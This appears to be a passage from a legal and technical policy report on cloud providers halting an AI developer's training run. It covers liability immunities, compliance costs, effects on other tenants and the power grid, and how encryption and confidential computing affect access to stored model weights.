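The two provisions treat honest mistakes differently. In the Sixth Circuit's *Long v. Insight Commc'ns of Cent. Ohio, LLC* (2015), Time Warner Cable gave investigators the wrong subscriber's details in response to a subpoena, and they searched an innocent family's home. When the family sued for breach of contract, among other claims, the court denied the company immunity under section 2703(e) but accepted its good-faith defense under section 2707(e). If a cloud provider stopped the wrong cluster by mistake, a shutdown law modeled on section 2703(e) might leave it liable, while one modeled on section 2707(e) would probably protect it.

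Section 230(c)(2) of the Communications Act protects online services that voluntarily and in good faith restrict access to material they consider obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". Obeying an order is not voluntary, so this immunity is more relevant to informal requests. Even then, the provider would have to persuade a court that a training run is "material". A provider with its own models could also have trouble claiming the immunity, because a federal appeals court held in *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019) that it does not cover blocking a rival's software to gain a competitive advantage.

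| Protection | Claims it bars | Does it fit a halted training job? |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 707 | Damages and penalties for obeying an order, perhaps only if a displaced customer sues | Yes |
| IEEPA | Claims over good-faith acts in reliance on the act | Yes, mainly if the developer is foreign |
| Stored Communications Act | Mostly claims over disclosing data | Doubtful |
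| Section 230(c)(2) | Claims over voluntary, good-faith restrictions on objectionable material | Doubtful, and not if an order compelled the halt |

### Orders that a court later strikes down

Section 707 applies even if a court later declares the order invalid. A developer could therefore persuade a court that the government had misused a supply law and still recover nothing from the provider.

Section 707 protects a provider only if the order it obeys was issued under the act. Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic had no basis in any statute, so a provider that obeyed it could not have relied on that protection.

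The provider would then depend on ordinary contract law. According to the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, a government order can excuse a company from performing even if the order is invalid. But the company must have acted in good faith, which may include trying to avoid the order. The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods, is similar. Under an official comment quoted in *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (Ainsworth, 1976), the test is whether the seller believed in good faith that the rule was valid, and the best evidence of that belief is that other businesses accept the rule too. Renting computers is not a sale of goods, but a judge could apply the same reasoning. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all kept working with Anthropic after Hegseth's post, so a fourth provider that dropped it would have found good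 faith harder to prove.

Courts have not expected providers to investigate every official document. In *Sams v. Yahoo! Inc.* (2013), the Ninth Circuit protected Yahoo from liability because the subpoenas looked valid and nothing about them suggested otherwise. In *Alexander v. Verizon Wireless Services*, Judge Elrod accepted that Verizon had relied in good faith on an officer's claim of an emergency. These cases concerned disclosing data, but they suggest that a signed order citing a real statute would be much safer to obey than a post on X.

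A provider that receives a court order has less choice. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld the contempt convictions of civil rights marchers who had disobeyed a constitutionally doubtful injunction, because they had not first challenged it in court. A provider should therefore usually obey a restraining order and appeal. Private plaintiffs, unlike the federal government, normally have to post security when they obtain such an order, and a wrongly restrained developer can recover some of its losses from that security.

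#### The telephone companies

Congress can also protect companies after they have helped the government. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency to intercept some communications without the court orders that surveillance law required. The New York Times revealed the program in December 2005. AT&T customers sued the company the next month, alleging that it had helped, and dozens of similar lawsuits followed.

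In July 2006, Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss the case against AT&T. He thought no reasonable company could have believed the alleged surveillance was legal. Congress then passed the FISA Amendments Act of 2008, which required courts to dismiss such lawsuits if the Attorney General certified certain facts, such as that the company had received written assurance that the President had authorized the program and that it was lawful. A judge could reject the certification only if substantial evidence did not support it.

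Supporters of the immunity argued that the companies had trusted the government during an emergency, could not defend themselves properly because the evidence was secret, and might refuse to help next time if they lost. Opponents replied that the law already protected companies that followed proper procedures. They said that excusing companies that had not done so would remove their reason to question unlawful requests and make it harder for the public to learn what the government had done.

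The customers also argued that the act was unconstitutional, partly because it gave the Attorney General too much power over pending cases. Judge Walker dismissed the lawsuits in June 2009. A federal appeals court upheld the immunity in December 2011, noting that customers could still sue the government. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2012, almost seven years after the first lawsuit.

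A cloud provider could not count on Congress to give it the same immunity. Congress took two and a half years to protect the telephone companies, and a frontier developer would probably lobby against an immunity that eliminated a large contract claim. The developer might also argue that Congress had taken its property without compensation. A provider would be better protected if it obtained a written statement of the order's legal basis before acting.

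### Informal requests

If an official telephones a provider and asks it to suspend a developer, the provider may still be able to defend itself under *Eastern Air Lines* as though it had received an order. In the 1960s, Eastern ordered about 100 jets from Douglas, later McDonnell Douglas. Ninety arrived late, by an average of 80 days. The manufacturer blamed the Vietnam War, because the government had asked its suppliers to fill military orders first. A jury found none of the delays excusable, and the trial court awarded Eastern $24.6 million.

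The trial judge had told the jury that only formal government orders could excuse a delay. The appeals court reversed the judgment, relying on "the reality of coercion". It found that resistance would have been futile because officials could issue formal orders and had warned companies that they would if the companies resisted. The informal policy therefore counted as an "act of government" under the contracts and as an order under section 707. The court ordered a new trial, in which McDonnell Douglas would be excused only for delays that the policy had caused.

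If a Commerce official was ready to issue an allocation order, a telephone call from that official would probably give a cloud provider the same protection from liability as the order. The provider could argue that refusing would have been futile. That argument would be weaker if the official had no power to order a suspension, and the provider would then need a contractual right to act, such as AWS's right to terminate at a government's request.

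#### When a request becomes coercion

The developer might also sue the official. The First Amendment prohibits officials from using threats to make private companies suppress someone else's speech, even if the officials have no direct power over those companies.

In June 2015, Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard demanding that they stop processing payments for Backpage, a classified advertising site he accused of facilitating sex trafficking. His letter mentioned a federal money-laundering law, and both companies cut off Backpage within days. In *Backpage.com v. Dart* (2015), a federal appeals court ruled that his letter was an unconstitutional threat and ordered him to stop. He had no authority to compel the card companies, but he wrote as a law enforcement official and hinted at legal consequences.

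If an official threatens a provider and it suspends a developer's computing in response, the developer might win lawsuits against both the official, because the threat was coercive, and the provider, because it could safely have refused.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association (NRA) claimed that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had pressured insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views on guns. She allegedly told one insurer that she would be less interested in prosecuting its unrelated violations if it helped. The Supreme Court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. The Court considered the wording and tone of Vullo's communications, her power over the insurers, whether they perceived a threat, and whether she mentioned adverse consequences. An official who asks a provider to suspend a developer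 while reviewing the provider's defense contracts would look more coercive than one who shares a safety concern and leaves the decision to the provider.

A developer would also have to prove that the pressure caused the suspension. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued federal officials who had urged social media companies to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs could not seek an injunction because they had not shown that the officials were likely to cause further restrictions. The companies had often moderated similar posts on their own judgment. A cloud provider with its own safety concerns or competing models could similarly claim that it would have suspended the developer anyway.

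A provider that claims it acted independently of government pressure would hurt its defense under *Eastern Air Lines*. To use government pressure as an excuse, the provider has to show that the pressure made it act. Amazon, for example, denied that a Senate inquiry caused it to drop WikiLeaks, so it could hardly have used the inquiry as a defense if WikiLeaks had sued.

These cases are about speech, and courts have not settled whether training a model counts as speech. A developer's First Amendment claim would be strongest if officials were punishing it for criticizing them, as Judge Lin found they were in Anthropic's case. The developer might have no First Amendment claim if officials were trying to prevent a biological attack.

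#### Who can sue whom

The developer's most direct claim is against the provider, for breach of contract or, as Parler alleged, wrongful interference with its business. It could not normally sue the provider under the First Amendment.

The developer can ask a court to stop a federal official from making further threats, but it will have trouble recovering damages. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to allow damages claims against federal officers for First Amendment retaliation. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which permits some lawsuits against the government, excludes claims for interference with contracts. State and local officials are easier to sue for damages, but they are immune if the law was not clear when they acted. A federal appeals court ruled in July 2025 that Vullo was immune for this reason.

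An injunction against the official might not restore the developer's computing. The court in *Backpage* could order the sheriff to withdraw his threat, but it did not order Visa and Mastercard to resume service.

### The cost of a two-week halt

Suppose the government wants a provider to halt a developer's training run for two weeks. The developer's contract lets it recover lost revenue, unlike AWS's standard terms, but caps the damages. All the figures below are assumptions.

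| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Price of the cluster | $10 million a day |
| Fees the developer does not pay during the halt | $140 million |
| Developer's loss from the delay | $500 million |
| Cap on damages | $300 million |
| Provider's legal costs | $10 million, or $2 million if immunity ends the case early |
| Developer's chance of winning if there is no immunity | 5% after a valid order, 20% after an order later found unlawful, 50% after an informal request |

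The provider's expected cost is:

cost = lost fees + chance of losing × damages + legal costs

For an order later found unlawful, this comes to $140 million + 20% × $300 million + $10 million = $210 million.

| Situation | Without immunity | With immunity |
|---|---|---|
| Valid order | $165 million | $142 million |
| Order later found unlawful | $210 million | $142 million |
| Informal request | $300 million | $142 million, if a court treats the request as an order |

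Immunity saves the provider $23 million when it complies with a valid order and $158 million when it acts on an informal request. It does not compensate for the lost fees, which become the largest cost. If a take-or-pay clause required the developer to keep paying, complying under immunity would cost the provider $2 million.

The cap matters most when the provider is likely to lose. Without it, the expected cost of acting on an informal request would be $400 million. If the contract instead contained AWS's standard terms and a court enforced them, the provider would lose about $150 million in all three situations, so immunity would add little.

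The provider also has to consider the penalty for refusing. Under IEEPA and the export control rules, the maximum civil penalty for a large transaction is generally twice its value. If the government treated the two weeks of computing as the transaction, the penalty could be $280 million. Suppose the provider believes there is a 40% chance that a court will find the order unlawful and it will pay nothing. The expected penalty for refusing would then be 60% × $280 million = $168 million.

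Without immunity, the expected cost of complying would be $183 million (60% × $165 million + 40% × $210 million), which is more than the cost of refusing. Immunity would reduce the cost of complying to $142 million, making compliance cheaper than refusal. Immunity can therefore change the decision when the provider doubts that an order is lawful. Export control law appears to lack such immunity, which could make a provider more willing to resist an "is informed" letter, although its executives would also have to consider the threat of prison.

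Immunity would not have this effect under the Defense Production Act, because complying would cost the provider far more in lost fees than the $10,000 maximum fine for refusing.

These figures leave out the provider's stake in the developer and the harm the training run might cause. If the provider refused a valid order and the model then injured people, the injured could cite the refusal as evidence of negligence. None of the immunities would clearly protect the provider, because it would not have complied with the order.

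### Compensation from the government

The provider and the developer might each try to recover their losses from the government, $140 million in fees for the provider and $500 million for the developer. After *Hercules*, neither could rely on section 707. The provider could ask for a written promise of reimbursement before it acted, but federal officials generally cannot promise money that Congress has not appropriated. Other laws let the government promise to cover some defense contractors' losses, but a provider that only switched off a customer might not qualify.

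The developer's other possible claim is under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. The precedents suggest that the outcome would depend on what the government did with the cluster. During the First World War, the government requisitioned the electricity generated at Niagara Falls, which cut off water that a paper company was entitled to use. In *International Paper v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the company compensation. A developer could make a similar claim if the government took over its reserved cluster for defense work.

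A claim for compensation would be much weaker if the government only wanted the chips switched off. In 1942, it ordered gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment would be available for more important mining. The Supreme Court refused the owners compensation in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) because the government had not taken possession of the mines or used them.

A developer could have trouble getting compensation even if the government used the cluster. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steel company's entire output for a year, so a customer could not get the steel it had contracted to buy at a low price. The Court held that the government had frustrated the customer's contract but had not taken it, so the customer received no compensation. The developer would argue that its right to a particular cluster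 was more like the paper company's right to water than a right to buy steel. If it lost and the provider was immune, it would probably bear the full $500 million.

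## Effects on other tenants and downstream users

A suspension can also harm people who have no part in the dispute. Other tenants may share a building, network or management software with the suspended developer, and many businesses and individuals depend on its models. How far the harm spreads depends mostly on what the provider switches off.

### What tenants share

Anthropic is the only listed user of the New Carlisle campus, so Amazon could shut down everything there without affecting another tenant's servers. When many customers share a pool of machines, the provider has to be more careful to avoid disrupting the others.

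| Shared part | Action that affects only the developer | Action that also affects other tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Account system | Revoke the developer's credentials | Take the sign-in service offline |
| Network | Disable the links to the developer's servers | Turn off a switch that several tenants use |
| Storage | Block access to the developer's files | Take the storage system offline |
| Job scheduler | Cancel the developer's job | Stop the scheduler |
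| Cooling | None | Turn off the cooling for a hall |
| Power | Turn off the developer's servers individually | Open a circuit breaker |

On a cluster reserved for one developer, most of the actions in the last column would affect only that developer. The main exception is the account system, which a provider normally runs for all its customers. Storage may be another exception.

In a shared cluster, opening a circuit breaker can shut down other users' jobs along with the developer's. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a cluster in which several jobs draw power through the same equipment. Each main switchboard has a budget of 3 megawatts and supplies about 1,600 chips on average. Opening its breaker would turn off all of those chips, regardless of who was using them.

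If a provider turned off even one server by mistake, it might halt another tenant's training run and force that tenant to restart from a checkpoint. Slowing a single chip can also delay an entire training job, because the other chips have to wait for it.

Turning off the cooling would be a poor way to stop a run, because it would affect every server in the hall and could damage the equipment. In a normal stop, the chips go idle and cool quickly. *Balance of power* (Gan and Ranganathan, 2025) describes chip temperatures at Google rising and falling by about 20°C during ordinary training. These swings can wear out the hardware over time, but one more temperature drop would add little to that wear.

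### The October 2025 AWS outage

A fault in a shared service can spread much further than a suspension normally would. On the night of October 19, 2025, two copies of an automated program at AWS interfered with each other and left the DynamoDB database service in the company's Northern Virginia region with an empty address record. Customers and many of AWS's own systems could no longer connect to the database, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025).

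One of those systems manages the physical servers that host virtual machines, and without it customers could not start new virtual machines. AWS restored the address record after about two and a half hours, but the server-management system then had so much work waiting that it stopped making progress. Once engineers had fixed that, a backlog of network updates left new machines without working connections. AWS's load balancers, which distribute requests among machines, began removing healthy machines from service because those machines were failing health checks.

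The AWS outage lasted about 14 and a half hours. Thousands of websites and apps, including Signal and Snapchat, crashed or slowed down, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*. Some customers could not sign in to AWS even outside the affected region. But virtual machines that were already running kept working, so a training run on them could have continued unless it needed replacement machines or one of the failed services.

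A targeted suspension changes one customer's permissions and stops that customer's machines. The shared database, sign-in service and network keep working, and other tenants' software does not need the suspended account unless those tenants are also the developer's customers.

A suspension could still affect other tenants if the provider applied it to the wrong accounts, as Google did with Railway. Stopping tens of thousands of virtual machines at once might also overload the provider's management software. During the AWS outage, the network system had to process updates for machines that had shut down as well as for new ones. The provider could reduce the risk of overload by stopping machines in batches, as long as it first blocked the developer from starting replacements.

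### What happens to the power supply

A large training run can affect electricity customers who don't use the cloud, because its chips work in lockstep and their power use falls together. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that an H100's power use can fall by 80% almost instantly, and estimates that a job on 50,000 chips might drop from 35 megawatts to 7.

In an ordinary training run, power use drops every few seconds when the chips pause their calculations to exchange results, then rises again. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, puts these swings at tens or hundreds of megawatts for the largest jobs. When a provider stops the run, power use drops in the same way but does not come back up.

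Generators cannot respond that quickly. Even a fast gas turbine can change its output by only 10 to 20 megawatts a minute, according to Jensen and colleagues. Until the generators catch up, the grid has too much power, which raises its frequency and voltage and can damage equipment.

The best evidence about sudden losses of this size comes from accidents in which data centers disconnected from the grid. On July 22, 2026, a power line in Northern Virginia failed, and data centers switched about 3,800 megawatts of demand to backup power. PJM, which operates the grid there, called it the largest such event in its history. PJM cut generation and brought the balance of supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, without significant effects on reliability.

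A loss of about 1,500 megawatts of demand in Virginia in July 2024 raised the grid's frequency from its normal 60 hertz to 60.047, according to Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), a commentary by an AWS engineer. That is within the 59.9 to 60.1 hertz range that Jensen and colleagues give for the US grid.

Suppose a provider stops a training run that uses 500 megawatts. Idle chips still draw 20% to 25% of full power, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, so demand would fall by 375 to 400 megawatts. That is about a tenth of what PJM lost in July 2026. Stopping one run is therefore unlikely to cause a blackout on a large grid.

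The danger is greater on a small grid, or at a site that runs on its own gas plant. Texas has a largely separate grid, and its operator has found that losing 2,000 to 2,600 megawatts of data center demand at once could destabilize the grid and trigger blackouts. OpenAI's Abilene site uses 824 megawatts before cooling, well below that threshold, but an order that stopped several large Texas sites at once could come close to the threshold.

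A sudden stop at one campus could also push other companies' nearby data centers onto their generators. In July 2026, a first group of data centers disconnected from the grid, which raised the local voltage and caused another 1,099 megawatts of data center demand to switch to backup power. Customers of the neighboring data centers would probably notice nothing unless the backup systems failed.

### How a staged stop helps

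A provider can stop the training at once but reduce the power gradually. Nvidia's recent systems have a feature that does this when a job ends abruptly. The chips keep drawing power without doing useful work, then taper off at a rate the grid can handle, according to the company's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*.

Choukse and colleagues explain that a cloud provider can program these settings without going through the tenant's operating system, so the feature could work on bare metal. But the chips need electricity to reduce their demand gradually, so demand would still fall suddenly if the provider cut each server's power through the controller on its circuit board.

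A safer sequence would be to disable the network links between the servers, which stalls the run, then let the chips reduce their power, and then turn the servers off. If the utility allowed the site to reduce demand by 100 megawatts a minute, a 400-megawatt reduction would take four minutes. That is short compared with the 80 minutes of the fast case described earlier, and the run would have stopped before the reduction began.

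Batteries can smooth the drop without wasting energy. Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype that spread a sudden fall in a rack's power over at least 30 seconds, but they have not shown it working across a full cluster. Other operators use software that fills the pauses in a run with pointless calculations. In the cluster with shared switchboards, this slowed training by less than 3%. If the software ran as part of the developer's job, it would be less useful in a forced stop, because ending the job would also end the smoothing.

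The provider should also warn the grid operator. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, recommends in *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) that planners find out how fast each data center can reduce its demand and that grid operators set up direct contact with data centers. These recommendations are not binding, but federal regulators have told NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards by December 31, 2026.

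Restarting the run needs similar care, because a sudden rise in demand can also upset the grid.

### Megaupload's customers

Suspending an account can also cut people off from data they have stored with the suspended company. When the US government shut down Megaupload in January 2012, customers lost access to lawful files along with the pirated ones. One customer, Kyle Goodwin, filmed high school sports in Ohio and kept his videos on Megaupload. His own hard drive failed shortly after the shutdown.

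Carpathia, the hosting company, still held the servers and was paying $9,000 a day, or about $3.3 million a year, to preserve them. Megaupload could not pay because the government had seized its assets. Once investigators had finished with the servers, the government told Carpathia it could delete the contents, according to EFF, the digital-rights group that represented Goodwin.

Carpathia instead asked the court in March 2012 to approve a way for customers to retrieve their files first. Goodwin supported the request and asked for the prompt return of his own files and those of other lawful users. The court told the parties to reach an agreement, but they made no progress, and in May Goodwin filed a motion for the return of his property, according to TorrentFreak's *Megaupload User Asks Court to Order Return of His Data* (2012).

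In its *Response of the United States to Non-Party Kyle Goodwin's Motion* (2012), the US government opposed making anyone but Goodwin pay for the retrieval. It later argued that he had not shown a legal interest in the property it had seized, according to Techdirt's *Justice Department Continues Handwaving To Avoid Facing Up To Its Questionable Behavior*. A year after the seizure, the court was still considering what form a hearing should take. It is unclear whether the court ever ruled on the motion or whether Goodwin got his videos back.

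An AI developer's customers could face a similar problem. Businesses may keep documents, conversation records and customized models in the developer's systems. If a cloud provider suspended the developer's account, it might preserve all of this data but be unable to tell which files belonged to which customer. Like Megaspeed's customers, these businesses would depend on a contract between two other companies.

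Returning customers' files would be harder than it was in the Megaupload case. The provider could not simply reopen the storage, because the developer might then copy out its checkpoints. A customized model may also include the developer's weights, so giving it to the customer could release the model the government wanted to contain. A provider could prepare by requiring developers to store customers' documents separately from model weights. A court could also specify in its order who must pay for storage and retrieval.

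### Stopping one job or the whole account

The largest group at risk is usually the people who use the developer's finished models. Suppose a developer answers 6 million requests an hour on provider A's machines and 4 million on provider B's. Provider A also hosts a training run on a separate cluster.

If A stops only the training run, the developer can still answer every request. If A suspends the whole account, the developer has to move 6 million requests an hour to B. If B has room for only 1 million more, 5 million requests fail every hour, or 1.68 billion over a two-week suspension. Some of the failed requests would come from software that doctors or customer service staff use at work, made by companies that may never have dealt with A.

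Customers who lost Fable 5 in June could switch to Anthropic's older models, but suspending a developer's whole account could take those away too. Customers who use the developer's models through A's managed model service would probably keep their access, because A runs that service itself.

To stop only the training run, A would need to know:

- which servers the run is using at that moment, since developers move chips between training and other work
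- what else runs on those servers or depends on them, such as the software that directs users' requests
- where the checkpoints are, so that it can block access to them without blocking customers' files
- how quickly the site can safely reduce its power use

The developer could give A most of this information in advance and keep it up to date. But a developer that wanted to protect its training run could mislabel the servers, or put essential public services on the same servers to make a shutdown more harmful, so A would have to check the developer's list against its own measurements of network traffic and power use.

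A simpler precaution is a contract requiring the developer to keep training and public services in separate accounts and on separate servers. A could then suspend the training account alone through its ordinary procedure. The developer would lose some freedom to move chips between the two, which could be expensive when chips are scarce. The developer might also try to resume training on the machines that serve its users, so A would need to monitor them after the suspension.

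## Encryption keys and confidential computing as limits on seizing model weights

A provider that suspends a training run still has the run's checkpoints in its storage but may not be able to read them. Control of the machines is enough to stop a run, but reading the weights or copying them in usable form requires either the encryption keys or access to the machines' memory while the weights are unencrypted. A developer can keep both from its provider, so a government might stop a run through the provider and still not obtain the model.

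### How providers encrypt stored weights

Cloud storage typically encrypts a file with a data key, a random number that is usually 32 bytes long. The data key then needs protection of its own, so the system encrypts it with a second key, the wrapping key. AWS calls this envelope encryption. A key service stores the wrapping key and controls who can use it. In outline, saving and reading a checkpoint works like this:

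1. The storage system requests a new data key from the key service and receives two copies, one readable and one encrypted with the wrapping key.
2. It encrypts the checkpoint with the readable copy, erases that copy and stores the encrypted one beside the checkpoint.
3. When someone wants to read the checkpoint, the storage system sends the encrypted data key back to the key service.
4. The key service checks that the person has permission, then decrypts the data key and returns it so that the storage system can decrypt the checkpoint.

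A copy of a 14-terabyte checkpoint is useless without its wrapping key, which is a few dozen bytes long. Destroying the key therefore has the same effect as destroying the checkpoint and every copy that relies on it.

AWS stores wrapping keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that encrypt and decrypt internally. AWS says the keys are readable only inside these devices and only while in use, and that it designed the service so that even its own employees cannot retrieve them. But a provider that can send the device a valid request can decrypt a file without ever seeing the wrapping key. What a provider could hand over under an order therefore depends on who can authorize that request.

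### Who holds the wrapping key

In the simplest arrangement, the provider manages the wrapping key and writes the rules for using it, so the provider could probably obey an order to hand over readable checkpoints.

A customer-managed key is also stored in the provider's key service, but the developer controls access to it. According to AWS, only roles and accounts that the customer administers can use or delete such a key. If AWS received an order, it could hand over the encrypted checkpoint, the encrypted data key and any records of who had used the wrapping key. To produce a readable checkpoint, it would need the developer's permission or would have to change its own system to bypass the developer's access rules. It is unclear whether a court could require such a change, because no higher court reviewed the similar order that Apple received over an attacker's iPhone.

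The developer can also keep the wrapping key outside the cloud, on its own premises or with another company. AWS calls this an external key store, and it works with most AWS services that accept customer-managed keys, including the main storage services. If the developer disconnects the store, every attempt to use its keys fails, according to AWS's *Disconnect an external key store*. An order to AWS would then produce only encrypted data. In October 2026, CoreWeave announced a similar option for customers' training and inference workloads.

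This protection has two gaps. Some AWS services briefly cache data keys, which keep working until the cache expires or the customer deactivates the resource. *AWS KMS XKS SoftHSM*, a personal blog post (jeremylem, 2026), points out that the provider could also have copied the data before encrypting it. A developer can avoid both problems for stored checkpoints by encrypting them with its own software before saving them.

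Keeping encryption keys outside the cloud provider makes a system less reliable. AWS's *External key stores* warns that for most customers the added risk of outages and delays will outweigh the security benefit. If a developer's key manager failed during a training run, the cluster might be unable to save checkpoints.

| Where the wrapping key is | What the provider could hand over under an order | Who could destroy access by deleting the key |
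|---|---|---|
| Provider's service, managed by the provider | Probably readable checkpoints | Provider |
| Provider's service, managed by the developer | Encrypted checkpoints, and readable ones only with the developer's permission or a change to the system | Developer, unless a suspension has locked it out |
| Outside the provider's cloud | Encrypted checkpoints | Developer, or whoever keeps the key for it |

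### Protecting weights while the chips use them

Encrypted storage does not protect weights during training, because the chips need them unencrypted to calculate with them. Cohere's *Security Model*, which documents the AI developer's hosting product, says that a cloud provider can normally read anything in its machines' main memory. Reading it is harder on bare-metal servers, but the provider still physically holds the hardware.

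Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by creating a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that covers the processor and the AI chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a version built from Intel processors and Nvidia chips. The hardware encrypts the protected area's main memory with keys that the provider's software never has. It also encrypts data traveling between the processor and the AI chips, and between AI chips.

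Before sending weights into this area, the developer needs proof, called attestation, that the area is genuine and is running the right software. Every Nvidia chip that supports attestation has a private signing key, built in at the factory, that software cannot read. When the machine starts, the hardware signs a report on its own state and on the software it has loaded. A verification service then compares the report with the expected values, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

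In the last step, if the report passes, a key-release service sends the model's decryption key into the protected area. The provider can then run the machine but cannot read the model, as Nvidia's *Architecture Summary* explains. Nvidia also has a version for bare-metal servers, which its *Confidential AI Solutions* describes as keeping the infrastructure provider "outside the trusted boundary".

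Encryption and confidential computing do not prevent the provider from switching the machine off. Lambda, for example, still operates the controller on the circuit board of each of its bare-metal servers and uses it to control how the server starts.

Attestation also gives another company some power over a restart. A developer that relied on Nvidia's verification service could not restart its protected machines if Nvidia refused to verify them. The check typically happens once, at startup, so a refusal would not stop a run already in progress. The developer might also be able to switch to a different verifier.

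Researchers have reported physical weaknesses in some confidential computing hardware, so this hardware may not keep out a determined provider that has the machines in its own building.

### Support and cost on large clusters

Confidential computing works well on a single server, but a frontier training run uses thousands of servers. Nvidia's Blackwell servers can protect up to eight linked chips. Its newer Vera Rubin NVL72 protects a rack of 72 AI chips and 36 processors. VentureBeat reports that it is the first system to do so at that scale. The 60,000-chip run described by Heim and colleagues would fill 834 of these racks, which would still have to exchange results.

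Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft, CoreWeave, Lambda, Nscale and SpaceXAI among the providers adopting Nvidia's technology. Their customers may not be able to use it yet. In October 2026, CoreWeave said only that it intended to offer protection for data in use, starting with selected bare-metal machines.

Two studies measured the overhead that confidential computing adds to training and got very different results. For *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), Lee, Wang and colleagues had to imitate the encryption between chips with their own software because Nvidia had not released the drivers they needed. Asad and Grunseid used Nvidia's actual encryption on its newer B200 chips.

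| Study | Training test | Chips | Extra time with protection on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-2-XL, default settings | 4 | About 41 times the normal time |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-2-XL, larger messages between chips | 4 | About twice the normal time |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-2-XL, weights divided among the chips | 2 | 21% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 41-billion-weight model, 16-bit numbers | 8 | 13% |
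| Asad and Grunseid | 41-billion-weight model, 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 43-billion-weight model that uses only some weights at a time | 8 | 11% |

Nearly all of the slowdown from confidential computing comes from communication. The chips calculate at their usual speed but have to encrypt what they send and decrypt what they receive. Lee and colleagues reduced the slowdown sharply by sending fewer, larger messages.

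The newer figures are a better guide to current hardware, although Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field. If training took 13% longer, a 90-day run would take about 102 days. A developer might accept that delay to protect a model worth billions of dollars, but neither study tested more than one server.

The slowdown could be much greater across many servers. AI chips normally send data straight to the network card, but Asad and Grunseid report that Nvidia's confidential mode blocks this on the system they tested. The data instead passes through the server's main processor, over an encrypted path that carries about 10 gigabytes a second. A 400-gigabit network card, a common type in large clusters, can carry 50 gigabytes a second. A new hardware standard would bring the network card inside the protected area, but their system did not support it yet.

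Confidential computing is much easier to use for serving a finished model than for training one. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 1% to 3% when the software was set up well, and 30% to 40% when it was not. In Nvidia's own tests, models ran at up to 98% of normal speed.

### Use by frontier developers

Developers' public statements are mostly about serving models. In *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, Anthropic announced a research paper it had helped write on protecting weights and users' data during inference. Cohere sells a service designed so that even Cohere cannot read customers' questions while the model answers them. SpaceXAI and Dell use Nvidia's technology to protect model weights on business customers' premises.

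No frontier developer appears to have said publicly that it trains its largest models with confidential computing. Some may do so without announcing it, but the network problem is a good reason not to train this way. Nvidia's technology also covers only Nvidia's AI chips, so a developer like Anthropic, which uses several makers' chips, would need other protection for the rest. For now, the developer's storage keys are a more likely obstacle than confidential computing to a provider that wants to read a suspended model.

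### What is left after a suspension

Suppose a developer saves an encrypted checkpoint every hour and keeps the wrapping key on its own premises. If the provider powers off the cluster 40 minutes after the last save, the machines lose everything in memory, including the last 40 minutes of training and the cached data keys. The provider still has tens of thousands of idle chips and the encrypted checkpoints, but it cannot decrypt the checkpoints without the wrapping key.

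Resuming the run requires a checkpoint and suitable chips, which the provider has, and the key and training software, which the developer has. Neither can resume the run on that cluster without the other. But encryption doesn't stop the developer from resuming the run from a copy of the checkpoint at another provider.

A government that took over the cluster, perhaps under the Defense Production Act, would obtain the chips but not a working model. This limits one kind of abuse, because officials could not order a suspension and then continue the training themselves.

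To inspect the model, an official would need the developer's cooperation or a court order requiring the developer to provide access to the key. The developer could provide access without surrendering the key itself, by setting its key-release service to send the key only to a protected machine running test software that the developer and the court had agreed on in advance. The court's expert would choose the tests and learn how the model behaved, but could not copy the weights. The half-trained model might need more work before it could give useful answers.

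Destroying access to the model is easier than inspecting it because either side can do it alone, the provider by deleting the checkpoints or the developer by deleting the key. If the key is stored in the provider's service, revoking the developer's credentials should prevent the developer from deleting it afterwards. The provider cannot prevent deletion this way if the key is stored outside its cloud, because the developer can delete it without logging in there.

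### Preservation orders

A court may want to preserve the checkpoints as evidence or so that the developer can resume the run if it wins. It could order the provider to keep the encrypted files and the encrypted data keys stored with them, and to override its normal schedule for deleting a suspended customer's data. Even if the provider complied fully, the files could be useless without keys that the developer controls. AWS states that if a customer permanently withdraws its outside keys, everything encrypted under them "becomes unrecoverable".

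The court would therefore need a second order forbidding the developer to delete, replace or disconnect the key. Serving both orders at the same moment would be safest, since a developer that heard about the first one could destroy the key within minutes. A judge could punish the developer for this but could not recover the checkpoint. If the developer were abroad, the judge might not be able to punish it either.

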